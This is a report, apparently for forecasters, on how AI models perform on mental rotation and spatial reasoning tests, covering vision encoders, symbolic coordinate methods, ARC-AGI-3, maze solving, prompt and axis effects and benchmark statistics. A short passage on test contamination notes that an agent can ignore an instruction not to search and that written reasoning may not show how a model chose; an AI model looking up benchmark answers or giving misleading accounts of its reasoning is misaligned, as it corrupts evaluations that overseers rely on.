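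But the language model is not always the weak part. Takishita, Gala and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that a strong language model can make up for poor information from the encoder. The studies of counting coloured blocks and reading a slant show that a model can hold visual facts and fail to use them. But those tasks don't require rotating anything, so the studies don't show that current encoders hold everything a difficult rotation needs.

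### The same tasks as pictures and as text

Another way to locate the failure is to give models the puzzles as text, which bypasses the image encoder. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) presented most of the tasks in its SPACE benchmark both as pictures and as grids of typed characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of these tasks, with the picture version first. Random guessing would score 25% on each.

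| Task | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation | 78.5 / 90.0 | 33.3 / 41.9 | 29.9 / 37.5 |
| Perspective taking | 80.0 / 75.0 | 26.5 / 55.5 | 21.8 / 50.0 |
| Adding two grids of dots | 98.0 / 98.0 | 40.5 / 93.5 | 48.0 / 91.5 |
| Recalling a sequence of taps | 100 / 100 | 68.0 / 82.5 | 56.5 / 97.5 |

In the perspective task, the solver imagines standing beside one object and facing another, and says where a third is. The text and picture versions of this task match closely, as do those of the last two tasks. People did about equally well on both versions, but the models did far better with text. GPT-4o could add the grids when it read them as characters, so its low score with pictures must come from how it handled the images.

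The mental rotation scores don't support that conclusion, because the text version is easier. The picture version uses three-dimensional block figures, while the text version uses flat patterns of characters and a limited set of turns. People scored 11.5 points higher on the text version, and the two models scored about 8 points higher. The simpler task could account for all of these gains.

The text scores show that models in 2024 were weak at rotation itself, not only at reading pictures. GPT-4o got only 41.9%, against 90% for people, even though the turns were simple and no encoder was involved.

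Models have since improved at spatial problems that come entirely in words. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), researchers wrote new sets of instructions for problems that psychologists had thought people could solve only with mental images. OpenAI's o3 family, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve them. The problems differ from SPACE's, so the scores can't be compared directly, but they suggest that reasoning about space in words is no longer the main obstacle for strong models. (A model that can turn a picture into coordinates or code may not need to imagine a rotation at all.)

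Longer reasoning does little to help a model that has misread the picture. BedBench examined 44 written chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and found a misreading of the image in 42 of them. On a task of matching an object to its flat outlines, two models averaged 51.5% without extended reasoning and 45.8% with the largest reasoning budgets.

### Letting software do the turning

Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, gave a model a program that could rotate objects. They used 40 cube-stack puzzles from SpatialViz-Bench. Each puzzle shows an original stack and three others, and the solver has to find the one that is not a rotation of the original. Guessing would get about a third right. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) got 50% without help, and none of the other models they retested got more than 40%.

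In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 could send the program commands such as "left:30" and get back pictures of the object after the turn. The program kept a 3D model of each object, so GPT-5.2 never had to work out any rotation itself. The researchers expected a large improvement, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 62.5% over ten runs, a gain of at most five puzzles. GPT-5.4 scored between 45% and 52%, though with a prompt tuned for GPT-5.2.

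When GPT-5.2 could also reset every object to a standard position, its accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%, depending on the prompt. After a reset, identical stacks give identical pictures, so the model only has to spot the one that differs. Like GPT-4o in the PureSpace experiment, GPT-5.2 could compare objects well once something else had lined them up.

GPT-5.2 was poor at lining up the stacks itself. Hayashi and Hirata gave it 80 pairs of matching stacks and up to 12 rounds to turn one stack until it looked like the other, and it succeeded with 14 pairs. VGGT, a vision model trained to work out camera positions, found the right turn for 41 of the same pairs. VGGT is also a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, so they think the difference comes from training rather than the basic design.

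They also tried turns of only 15 degrees, in six directions, and asked GPT-5.2 which way the object had moved. Only one answer was correct, and that may have been luck, since the model answered "right" four times out of six. For a downward turn it answered "up", because it could see the top of the object.

Hayashi and Hirata conclude that the model lacks basic visual skills it would need to use the program: reading depth from a flat picture, seeing two pictures as moments in one movement, and predicting the next view. They also think the model reasons in words about an object's parts when it should be examining the picture. The evidence for this point is weaker, since it comes mainly from the model's explanations.

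The model may also have trouble comparing the pictures. In one run, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to request a full circle of views and look for a match, so it hardly had to plan its turns, but it still scored only 52.5%. The researchers think it struggled to pick out the matching view from a long series. However, the circle didn't always include the exact angle, so some puzzles may have had no perfect match.

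Research on depth supports part of their diagnosis. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) includes a test in which models estimate the distance to a marked point, and GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.41 on a scale where 1 is best. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses scenes in which an object's height in the picture is a misleading cue to its distance. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at judging depth fell to 42.8% and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's to 7.4%, both below chance. Rules of thumb like "higher means farther" could easily fail on a stack of cubes, where a block may be higher because it sits on top of another.

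Pictures of the intermediate steps don't necessarily help either. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) used multi-step visual puzzles to test models that can both read and draw pictures. The models' own drawings accumulated errors, but supplying correct ones didn't solve the problem.

### Why rotation scores can change while text scores stay still

Replacing only the vision encoder could change a model's rotation score without affecting its text scores, because text questions never pass through the encoder. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, tried several encoders in LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, with the same starting language model and training procedure. Replacing CLIP with an encoder called AIMv2 raised a counting score from 46.8% to 73.9% but lowered a score for reasoning about maps from 38.4% to 33.9%. None of their tests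 involved mental rotation, so we don't know whether the change would raise or lower a rotation score, or by how much.

Image resolution could matter too, but Alam and colleagues resized every picture to 256 pixels a side and did not test other sizes.

New training data can raise scores substantially without any change to the encoder. Qwen3.5-27B gained more than 65 points on BedBench's counting task after training on 800 examples, which a developer could generate quickly. If rotation puzzles respond similarly, a model could go from near chance to a good score between two releases. The gain might also be narrow, as it was for Qwen3.5-27B, which learned to count the colours but often couldn't tell from the pictures which colours were most common.

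Further training can also lower scores. In *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), a probe read depth less accurately from a vision-language model's last layers after the model was trained to control a robot. This result comes from a single pair of models, but it shows that training for one purpose can damage visual information that another task needs.

Companies seldom announce a new encoder for their closed models or describe the pictures added to the training data, and outsiders can't run probes on those models. Published limits on image size are one of the few visible clues. A forecaster should therefore give recent scores on picture tasks more weight than text scores, and allow for a wider range of results than for a text task with a similar record.

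## Can a model solve a rotation puzzle without rotating anything?

A solver who knows the coordinates of each cube in a figure can use arithmetic to tell a rotated copy from a mirror image, without imagining any movement. Language models are already very good at arithmetic, so a model that fails rotation puzzles could start to solve them once it can work out the coordinates from the picture. Its score might then rise much faster than its past scores on rotation tests suggest.

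### A worked example

Take a figure of five cubes. Let $x$ count steps to the right, $y$ steps away from the viewer and $z$ steps up. The cubes lie at

$$(0,0,0),\ (1,0,0),\ (2,0,0),\ (2,1,0),\ (2,1,1)$$

Subtracting each cube's coordinates from the next cube's gives the steps $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The first two steps go the same way, so the figure has three arms. They point right, away and up:

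$$a = (1,0,0), \quad b = (0,1,0), \quad c = (0,0,1)$$

The determinant combines the three directions into one number:

$$\det(a,b,c) = a_1(b_2c_3 - b_3c_2) - a_2(b_1c_3 - b_3c_1) + a_3(b_1c_2 - b_2c_1)$$

When the arms are at right angles to one another, the result is always +1 or −1. The sign shows which way the chain twists: +1 means it twists like an ordinary screw, and −1 means it twists like a screw seen in a mirror. For this figure,

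$$\det(a,b,c) = 1(1 \cdot 1 - 0 \cdot 0) - 0 + 0 = +1$$

A quarter turn about the vertical axis, counterclockwise as seen from above, moves each point $(x,y,z)$ of the figure to $(-y,x,z)$. Swapping left and right in the original figure produces its mirror image, moving each point $(x,y,z)$ to $(-x,y,z)$.

| Figure | Cubes | Arm directions | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (2,0,0), (2,1,0), (2,1,1) | (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | +1 |
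| Quarter turn | (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,2,0), (−1,2,0), (−1,2,1) | (0,1,0), (−1,0,0), (0,0,1) | +1 |
| Mirror image | (0,0,0), (−1,0,0), (−2,0,0), (−2,1,0), (−2,1,1) | (−1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | −1 |

For the turned figure, only the middle term of the formula is nonzero, and it gives $-1 \times \big((-1) \cdot 1 - 0 \cdot 0\big) = +1$. For the mirror image, only the first term is nonzero, and it gives $-1 \times (1 \cdot 1 - 0 \cdot 0) = -1$.

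Rotating the shape through any angle, around any axis, leaves the determinant unchanged, while a mirror reflection reverses its sign. The solver can start from either end of the chain, because switching ends reverses both the three directions and their order, and the effects on the sign cancel.

If a puzzle's two drawings must show either the same object or mirror images, the solver only has to compare two signs. When some wrong options have a different structure, as on the Vandenberg and Kuse test, the solver must also compare the arms' lengths. Shepard and Metzler's ten-cube figures have four arms, which give one determinant for the first three arms and another for the last three.

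A solver that works this way does the same calculation for a 20-degree turn as for a 180-degree one. Human response times rise with the angle, so they would predict such a solver's mistakes poorly, except where a turn also hides some of the cubes.

### How small reading errors become large score differences

A wrong coordinate can reverse the answer. If the solver places the last cube below its neighbour instead of above it, at (2,1,−1), the third arm points down, the determinant becomes −1, and the answer changes from "same" to "mirrored".

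A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a solver reverses the direction of each arm with probability $q$, and that these errors are independent. Comparing two three-armed figures involves six directions. The answer is right when the number of reversals is even, because two reversals cancel, and the probability of this is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1 + (1-2q)^6}{2}$$

A solver who reads 90% of the directions correctly will get 63% of the puzzles right, compared with 50% for guessing. At 98%, the score rises to 89%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which real errors won't be, because depth is harder to read than left and right. But the example shows how a modest improvement in reading pictures could look like a sudden gain in the ability to rotate objects.

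A strong text reasoner's score therefore depends partly on whether the picture can be put into symbols. Stacks of cubes suit this well because each cube has a place on a grid. Silhouettes, like those in the RoTA-Bench test, are much harder to describe. Drawing the axes on the Purdue pictures gives a model some of the coordinates it needs. Even cubes can be hard to read, as the models' low scores on BedBench show.

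The score also depends on whether the model translates the drawings into coordinates. A model that instead compares their general look may guess on a puzzle it could have solved with coordinates.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

A striking recent example of a model succeeding with symbols comes from games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games from ARC Prize, which makes tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*.

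ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for the model, which OpenAI released in September. The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls what information the model receives and retains. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

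Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reported the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at launch, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

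On these figures, a March prediction that the score would reach at least 90% by the end of November would have been right for the adapted setup and wrong for the standard one.

For GPT-6 Astra, memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, which turns extra reasoning off. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at that setting and 62.7% at the highest. On games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

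Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 test gave little indication of how much Astra would improve on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%. On ARC-AGI-3 they scored 7.8% and 30.2%. Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 99.9% and 62.7%. OpenAI's footnote about changed settings applies only to the 99.9%, so it is probably fairer to compare the older models with the 62.7%. By that comparison, Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 54.9 points on ARC-AGI-3, although it led by only 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2.

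#### How Astra played

ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic model, writing down objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms in order. Another gives the turn number, the player's position as (24,20) and the direction the player faces.

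In one game, part of the mechanism rotates. Astra recorded that part's orientation as an index number and the "rotate" control as a pair of coordinates, so it could track a turn by changing a number, much as the worked example above does with its coordinates.

Astra went further when it could run code. For a maze-like game with moving guards, it wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no such help.

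Astra's notes show that it could represent these games in symbols, but they do not prove that the shorthand caused its high scores. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models. Astra also did best when it could keep its hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't read.

The games are also easier to put into symbols than most pictures of solid objects. Their rules are fixed, and Astra could record a position as two whole numbers. A solver looking at a drawing of stacked cubes has to infer a third number, depth. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence of what a model can do after translating a scene into symbols, but weak evidence of how well it would translate a rotation puzzle.

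#### What ARC Prize expected

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to stay ahead on action efficiency, the number of moves needed to finish a level. It thought a model that solved a game might still need far more exploration than a person. To set a baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level.

Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks frontier models show a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

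The expectation was reasonable, but nobody can give it a Brier score because it came without a probability or a date. It addressed how a model would succeed but left open how soon. If scores on new tasks follow an all-or-nothing pattern, a forecaster should put more probability on very low and very high scores and less on those in between.

### Mazes: translating a picture and then searching it

*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested the symbolic route on pictures of mazes. BFS, or breadth-first search, finds a shortest path by exploring outward one step at a time. For each maze, the model has to list the exact moves of a shortest path or report that there is no way through. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) solved 96 of the 100 main mazes with a medium reasoning budget but only 15 with none.

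In their visible working, the models first wrote the maze out as rows of walls and open squares, then tried paths in words until one seemed to work. The evidence for this account is strongest for Claude models, which show their working. For GPT-5.5, the evidence is mainly that its score rose with its reasoning budget, but a model could use that budget for reading the picture as well as for searching for a path.

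Rodríguez Salgado also told models not to write a grid and to trace the path by eye, as a person would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started listing the rows anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the usual one. At least on mazes, models seem to use symbolic methods without being told to.

Claude's failures came mostly from the first stage. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both read one 8 by 8 maze as 10 by 10, then searched that incorrect grid. When Rodríguez Salgado supplied the correct grid as text, the scores changed completely. All four results come from runs with a low reasoning budget.

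| Model | Maze as a picture | Correct grid as text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Opus 4.7 did about as well with text as GPT-5.4 did with pictures (85 or 91, depending on the budget). A prediction of Opus 4.7's picture score based on its text score would have been off by 59 points.

The same comparison would help with a new rotation puzzle. If a model reasons well about a shape from coordinates given as text but can't write down the coordinates from the pictures, better vision could raise its score quickly. If it does badly at both, better vision alone probably won't be enough.

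The symbolic route also becomes harder as the maze grows. GPT-5.5 got only four of ten mazes right when they measured 20 by 20 squares. Three of those four had no path, so it found a path in only one of the seven mazes that had one. Rodríguez Salgado argues that long paths use up the model's token budget before it can finish searching, but GPT-5.5 hit the limit on only two of the six mazes it failed. On another of the six, it wrongly reported that there was no path.

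In the remaining three, GPT-5.5 gave the right path length but a path that didn't match the answer key. The key lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so some of these answers may have been valid.

Length should matter less for rotation puzzles, where a model is much more likely to fail by misreading a cube than by running out of tokens. A ten-cube figure needs only ten sets of coordinates, and even a Purdue item has only eight drawings to describe.

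### Left, right and the order of multiplication

A model can also go wrong after it has the correct coordinates. *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reports results on 80 questions about 3D space. The questions are text, some with a data file describing a scene, so the models don't have to read a picture. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 93.8%, but none of the 16 models got more than 7 of the 12 questions on vectors right.

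All 16 models failed two of the vector questions. One asked for the direction to a character's left, and the other for the angle of a turn, with a plus or minus sign to show which way it went. Snap found that models commonly multiplied two vectors in the wrong order, gave right instead of left, or reversed the sign of a turn.

The order matters because the cross product, which turns two directions into a third at right angles to both, reverses when they change places:

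$$b \times c = -(c \times b)$$

The determinant in the worked example equals $a \cdot (b \times c)$. For that figure, $b \times c$ is $(1,0,0)$, which gives +1, while $c \times b$ is $(-1,0,0)$, which gives −1. Swapping $b$ and $c$ by mistake for only one of the two drawings changes the answer, just as misreading depth in one of them does.

The choice of axes can cause the same trouble. Some 3D programs use right-handed axes, as in the worked example, and others use left-handed ones. Multiplying "up" by "forward" gives left in the first kind and right in the second, so a model that assumes the wrong kind will get the direction backwards even if its arithmetic is correct.

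This should lower scores on some rotation puzzles more than others. In a same-or-mirrored puzzle, the solver can use either convention as long as it uses the same one for both drawings. In a SpinBench item that describes a clockwise turn, the solver has to use the same convention as the question.

More reasoning did not fix these errors. In Snap's earlier tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% with reasoning turned up or down, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 2 points lower with more reasoning. According to Snap, longer thinking doesn't help a model that starts from the wrong convention. In the mazes, by contrast, extra reasoning let a model try more paths, and GPT-5.5's score rose by 81 points.

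Models probably understand direction better than the vector results suggest. Some questions required a set sequence of operations, and models lost marks for skipping one or omitting the final answer line. So when every model fails a question, the marking rules may be part of the reason. Models that fail to follow a 3D program's conventions may still do well on a multiple-choice rotation puzzle.

### Reading a picture through code

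A model that can run code can use programs to measure an image in addition to viewing it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes VIALS-AA, a test of 161 questions about scientific images. Every model can run Python on the image files, but only models that accept images can also view them. A text-only model must therefore work from what its programs extract, such as pixel values, edges or printed labels.

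It is therefore unsafe to predict a score at chance just because a model has no vision. A program could find the corners of a block figure and pass their positions to a text-only model, though even a good program can measure the wrong thing. The model would then have to work out the depth.

In one question from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models had to estimate a protein's molecular weight from the position of a faint spot on a gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image, looked at it and gave the right range. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also got it right by measuring the spot's height against reference bands. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times, with grids and guide lines, and got it wrong. It seems to have measured from the printed label beside the spot.

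Models that measured more didn't reliably score better on the whole test either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet used its tools 3.6 times as often. Models also didn't always repeat a success on the same question. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but Astra solved 63% all three times and Kimi only 45%.

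A model could in theory draw the object after the turn instead of measuring a picture or calculating coordinates, but this seems less promising for now. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Wen (2026) gave image and video generators written problems to solve inside a picture. The generators succeeded only when a text component had already supplied the answer. Wen also trained new models only on images, and these learned to work through written problems step by step in pictures. The weakness may therefore come from how developers train today's generators.

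A model may still be able to work with a picture as numbers when it is forbidden to use tools. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) converted a small picture of a playing card into a text file of colour values that left out the picture's width and height. They told Astra to use no tools except to read the file. Astra correctly guessed that the picture was probably the jack of spades, and it was right again when they changed the width.

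The card came from Wikipedia, so Astra may have recognised a familiar design. Naming a card is also much easier than finding the depth of every cube in a new figure. Still, the picture never passed through Astra's vision encoder, so a forecaster can't assume that a model will have to solve a test by sight just because the test bans tools.

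## How much does the score depend on how the test is given?

In October 2026, Monjoree and Yan reported giving the Revised Purdue test to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Its scores on the same questions ranged from 13% to 100%. The main changes between runs were to the prompt and to some lines drawn on the pictures.

### One model, eight scores

Monjoree and Yan used two sets of pictures: the ordinary test and a version with labelled x, y and z axes drawn over the objects. In the baseline run, GPT-5.6 answered the five-option questions from screenshots, with its reasoning setting on high.

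They then tried a structured prompt with five steps. GPT-5.6 first had to describe the example object before and after its turn, and name the turn (for example, 90 degrees clockwise around the z-axis). It then described the second object and chose a distinctive feature, such as a notch. Next it applied the turn in words and predicted where the feature and the axes would end up. It compared each option with that prediction in a table, then gave an answer and a confidence rating.

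Two more prompts extended this one. The first included worked solutions to five of the test's questions, which left 25 for scoring. The second had GPT-5.6 try another strategy whenever its confidence was low.

| Prompt | Plain pictures | Pictures with axes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |
| Structured steps | 12 of 30 (40%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Structured steps, five worked examples | 12 of 25 (48%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
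| Structured steps, retries | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 29 of 30 (96.7%) |

The three structured prompts did about equally well.

The undergraduates in Yoon's 2011 study averaged 63.6%, and only about 1% of them got every question right. They saw the plain pictures, so the comparable model scores are those in the middle column, which are all below the human average.

### The gains do not add up

On the plain pictures, the structured prompt raised the score by 26.7 points. With the baseline prompt, the axes raised it by 13.3 points. If the two changes worked independently, using both should give

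$$13.3 + 26.7 + 13.3 = 53.3\%$$

The actual score was 100%, or 14 more correct answers than this predicts. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present. Adding the axes raised the score by 13 points with the baseline prompt and by 60 points with the structured one.

Adding percentages can mislead, so it's worth repeating the calculation with odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The baseline odds are 4 to 26. The structured prompt multiplies them by 4.33 and the axes by 2.36:

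$$\frac{4}{26} \times 4.33 \times 2.36 \approx 1.58$$

Odds of 1.58 correspond to a score of 61%. A forecaster who knew the other three scores and used either method would have been wrong by about 40 points or more.

### What the axes supply

A sample answer in Monjoree and Yan's paper shows how the axes help. The example object's x-axis first points down and to the left, its y-axis down and to the right, and its z-axis up. After the turn, x points down and to the right, y points up and to the right, and z still points up, so the object has made a quarter turn around the vertical.

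The second object's axes start in the same positions as the example's, so the same turn must bring them to the same end positions. The options evidently have axes too, since the prompt has GPT-5.6 check the x, y and z axes of each one. The solver can look for the option whose three arrows point the same way as those on the turned example. In the sample answer, that was option B, which was correct.

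A solver can do this without imagining a rotation or even looking at the second object. It is easier than finding the coordinates of each cube in a figure and comparing determinants, because the arrows are already drawn and labelled.

This shortcut would explain the interaction. The axis arrows contain enough information to solve the puzzle, and the structured prompt tells the model to compare them. With the baseline prompt, GPT-5.6 may not have found this shortcut. On the plain pictures, the structured prompt tells the model to assume a set of axes and then leave the axis columns out of its table, so it has to judge the shapes.

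Monjoree and Yan explain the result with dual-coding theory, the idea that people process words and images in two linked systems. On this view, the labelled axes help the model connect its verbal reasoning to the picture. That may also be true, but the shortcut is easier to test. One could erase the objects and leave only the arrows. If GPT-5.6 still scored near 100%, the altered test would be measuring the ability to match arrows.

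Another test would be to draw axes on the example and the second object but leave them off the options. Branoff did this in *The Effects of Adding Coordinate Axes to a Mental Rotations Task* (1998) with 81 students, who took two rounds of the original Purdue test. In the second round, students with axes averaged 25.7 out of 30 and those without averaged 24.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups improved with practice, but the group with axes sped up less, apparently because the extra lines took time to read.

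Later that year, Branoff and Connolly repeated the experiment at two universities (*The Addition of Coordinate Axes to the Purdue Spatial Visualization Test*). Students whose test included the axes scored 1 to 2 points higher than those without them at North Carolina State, but 1 to 2 points lower at Purdue, where many of the volunteers may not have tried their best.

Axes on the question alone made little difference to people, while GPT-5.6 answered 18 more questions correctly when the options had them too. The human studies didn't test axes on the options, so there is no human score to compare with the 100% score. Many people would probably find the shortcut if the options had axes.

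The axes may also affect the gap between men's and women's scores. At North Carolina State, men outscored women on the plain pictures but not significantly on those with axes. At Purdue, men did better on both. Maeda and Yoon (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis on Gender Differences in Mental Rotation Ability*, combined 70 estimates of this gap on the Purdue test, partly to find out how testing conditions affect it.

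#### Older models gained nothing from the axes

The 100% score shows that GPT-5.6 can read labelled arrows reliably and follow a long procedure. Earlier models apparently couldn't. In 2024, Monjoree and Yan added axes to the test for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2, and all three still scored within the range expected from guessing.

In another test, the models saw only the example object, with axes, and had to describe how it had turned. GPT-4 did best overall but described only 7 of the 30 turns correctly: 5 of the 14 around a single axis and 2 of the 16 around several.

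In that study, axes didn't matter for the models tested, at least with a simple prompt. A forecaster who read it in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that axes don't matter in general, but an effect measured on one generation of models may be quite different in the next.

### How firm are these numbers?

Thirty questions is a small sample. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For $n$ questions and an observed score $\hat{p}$, the Wilson interval is

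$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

For 4 right out of 30, this gives a range of about 5% to 30%. The chance level of 20% is well inside that range, so there is no good evidence that GPT-5.6 did worse than a guesser. About a quarter of guessers would get 4 or fewer right and about a quarter would get 8 or more, so both baseline scores are consistent with guessing.

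With the structured prompt, the model scored 12 out of 30 on plain pictures, which has an interval of 25% to 58%. Random guessing would score that high only about 1% of the time, so the model probably had some skill there. The interval for 30 out of 30 is 89% to 100%.

These ranges also make the size of the interaction uncertain. If GPT-5.6 was guessing in both baseline runs, its true score in each was 20%. In that case, the axes alone added nothing and the prompt alone added 20 points, so the predicted score for the two combined drops to 40% and the interaction grows from 47 points to 60. The interaction is still hard to dismiss, especially since all three structured prompts show the same pattern.

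Each score also comes from one answer per question, and a model may answer differently the next time. In *Defining and Evaluating Visual Language Models' Basic Spatial Abilities*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave each of 13 older models the Purdue test three times. GPT-4o averaged 21%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points between runs, or nearly two questions. The 13 models' averages ranged from 10% to 26.7%, so GPT-5.6's baseline score on plain pictures was no better than theirs.

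It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the prompt. Monjoree and Yan ran all their experiments through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has tools for tasks such as slicing images. But they call the baseline the "basic" model and the others "agentic", so the model may have used its tools more in the structured runs.

#### Could GPT-5.6 have known the answers?

Monjoree and Yan keep the 30 questions out of their papers to protect the test, but anyone can download them. Xu and colleagues put them in *BasicSpatialAbility*, a dataset on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing data and models. According to its page, the files include "the original tests and the correct answers". The page marks the test questions as for evaluation only, but that won't stop a program that collects training data from the web.

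In a separate run, Monjoree and Yan told GPT-5.6 to look for the answers online. It scored 100% and cited this dataset as its source.

In the main experiments, the researchers told the model not to search the internet. Cutting off its access would have been safer, since an agent can ignore an instruction. But contamination doesn't explain the pattern of scores well. The original test has no axes, so a model that had memorised or looked up the answers should have scored at least as well on the plain pictures as on those with axes, yet it never got more than 48% of the plain ones right.

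Monjoree and Yan also cite the model's written reasoning as evidence that it worked the answers out. This evidence is less convincing, because the written steps may not show how the model chose. In one sample answer, GPT-5.6 was supposed to predict how the object would look and then compare the options. Its prediction reads "option C geometry", so it had already singled out an option. It then chose E with low confidence, tried a second strategy and settled on C, which was correct.

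Changing the order of the options is a simple way to check whether a model has memorised the answer letters. For his second round, Branoff moved the right answers to new positions at random. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter method, which repeats each question with the options rotated and gives credit only if the model is right every time. With five options, random guessing would pass one question in 3,125. A model that had memorised what the right picture looked like could still pass, so new questions are a better check.

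### Asking for reasoning can lower a score

A structured prompt helped GPT-5.6, but asking a model to reason step by step doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues tested models on SpatialViz-Bench in two ways, asking either for the answer alone or for the reasoning first. Among the 14 open models in the results table that were tested both ways, asking for reasoning lowered the scores of 12, raised one slightly and left one unchanged. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct fell the most, from 32.4% to 23.9%, which is about the level of guessing.

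The losses were concentrated in tasks that depend entirely on the pictures, such as rotating stacks of cubes. Wang and colleagues think having to write an explanation interferes with these models' visual judgement. They also tested whether the marking method had caused the drop by using two rules for finding the answer in a model's response. For the three models they compared, the choice of rule changed the size of the drop by at most 1.2 points.

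The paper concludes that step-by-step prompts help strong closed models, but the evidence is mixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 26.9% without reasoning to 32.5% with a step-by-step prompt, and GPT-4o barely changed, while the other two closed models tested both ways fell by about 4 points each. Claude's gain also depended on the prompt's wording, since a different step-by-step prompt raised its score only to 28.3%.

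These results don't contradict those for GPT-5.6. They come from older models, and the prompts asked for reasoning in general. Monjoree and Yan's prompt instead set out a method and, when the pictures had axes, gave the model something definite to compare.

The layout of the question can matter too. Xu and colleagues also used a 30-item test about the shapes that appear when a plane cuts through a solid. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 47.8% when the question and options were in one image, but 23.3% when the researchers separated the answer choices. Scores for the other four models they compared changed by less than 6 points. With the new layout, Qwen went from 11 points ahead of GPT-4o to 10 points behind.

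### When a model runs out of room to answer

A model can also lose marks because it doesn't finish its response. When Cai and colleagues ran SpatialViz-Bench, they limited each response to 16,384 tokens and counted anything longer as wrong. Grok-4, a 2025 model from xAI, often reasoned past the limit. It scored 19.4%, below the 25.1% expected from guessing.

Bad luck could explain GPT-5.6's 13%, but not Grok-4's score on SpatialViz-Bench. That benchmark is large enough that the 95% interval for Grok-4's score is only about 17% to 22%, entirely below chance. Grok-4 also scored highest of any model on a version of MindCube when Cai and colleagues used MindCube's own prompt, so it wasn't generally bad at spatial questions.

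If a model fails to finish a share $u$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the rest right, its score is

$$s = (1-u)\,a$$

A model that gets 40% of its finished answers right but hits the output limit before finishing half of the questions will score 20%. Raising the limit could double its score without changing the model. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since the questions that take longest are likely to be the hardest. A score clearly below chance on a large test is a good reason to count the unfinished answers before drawing conclusions about the model's ability.

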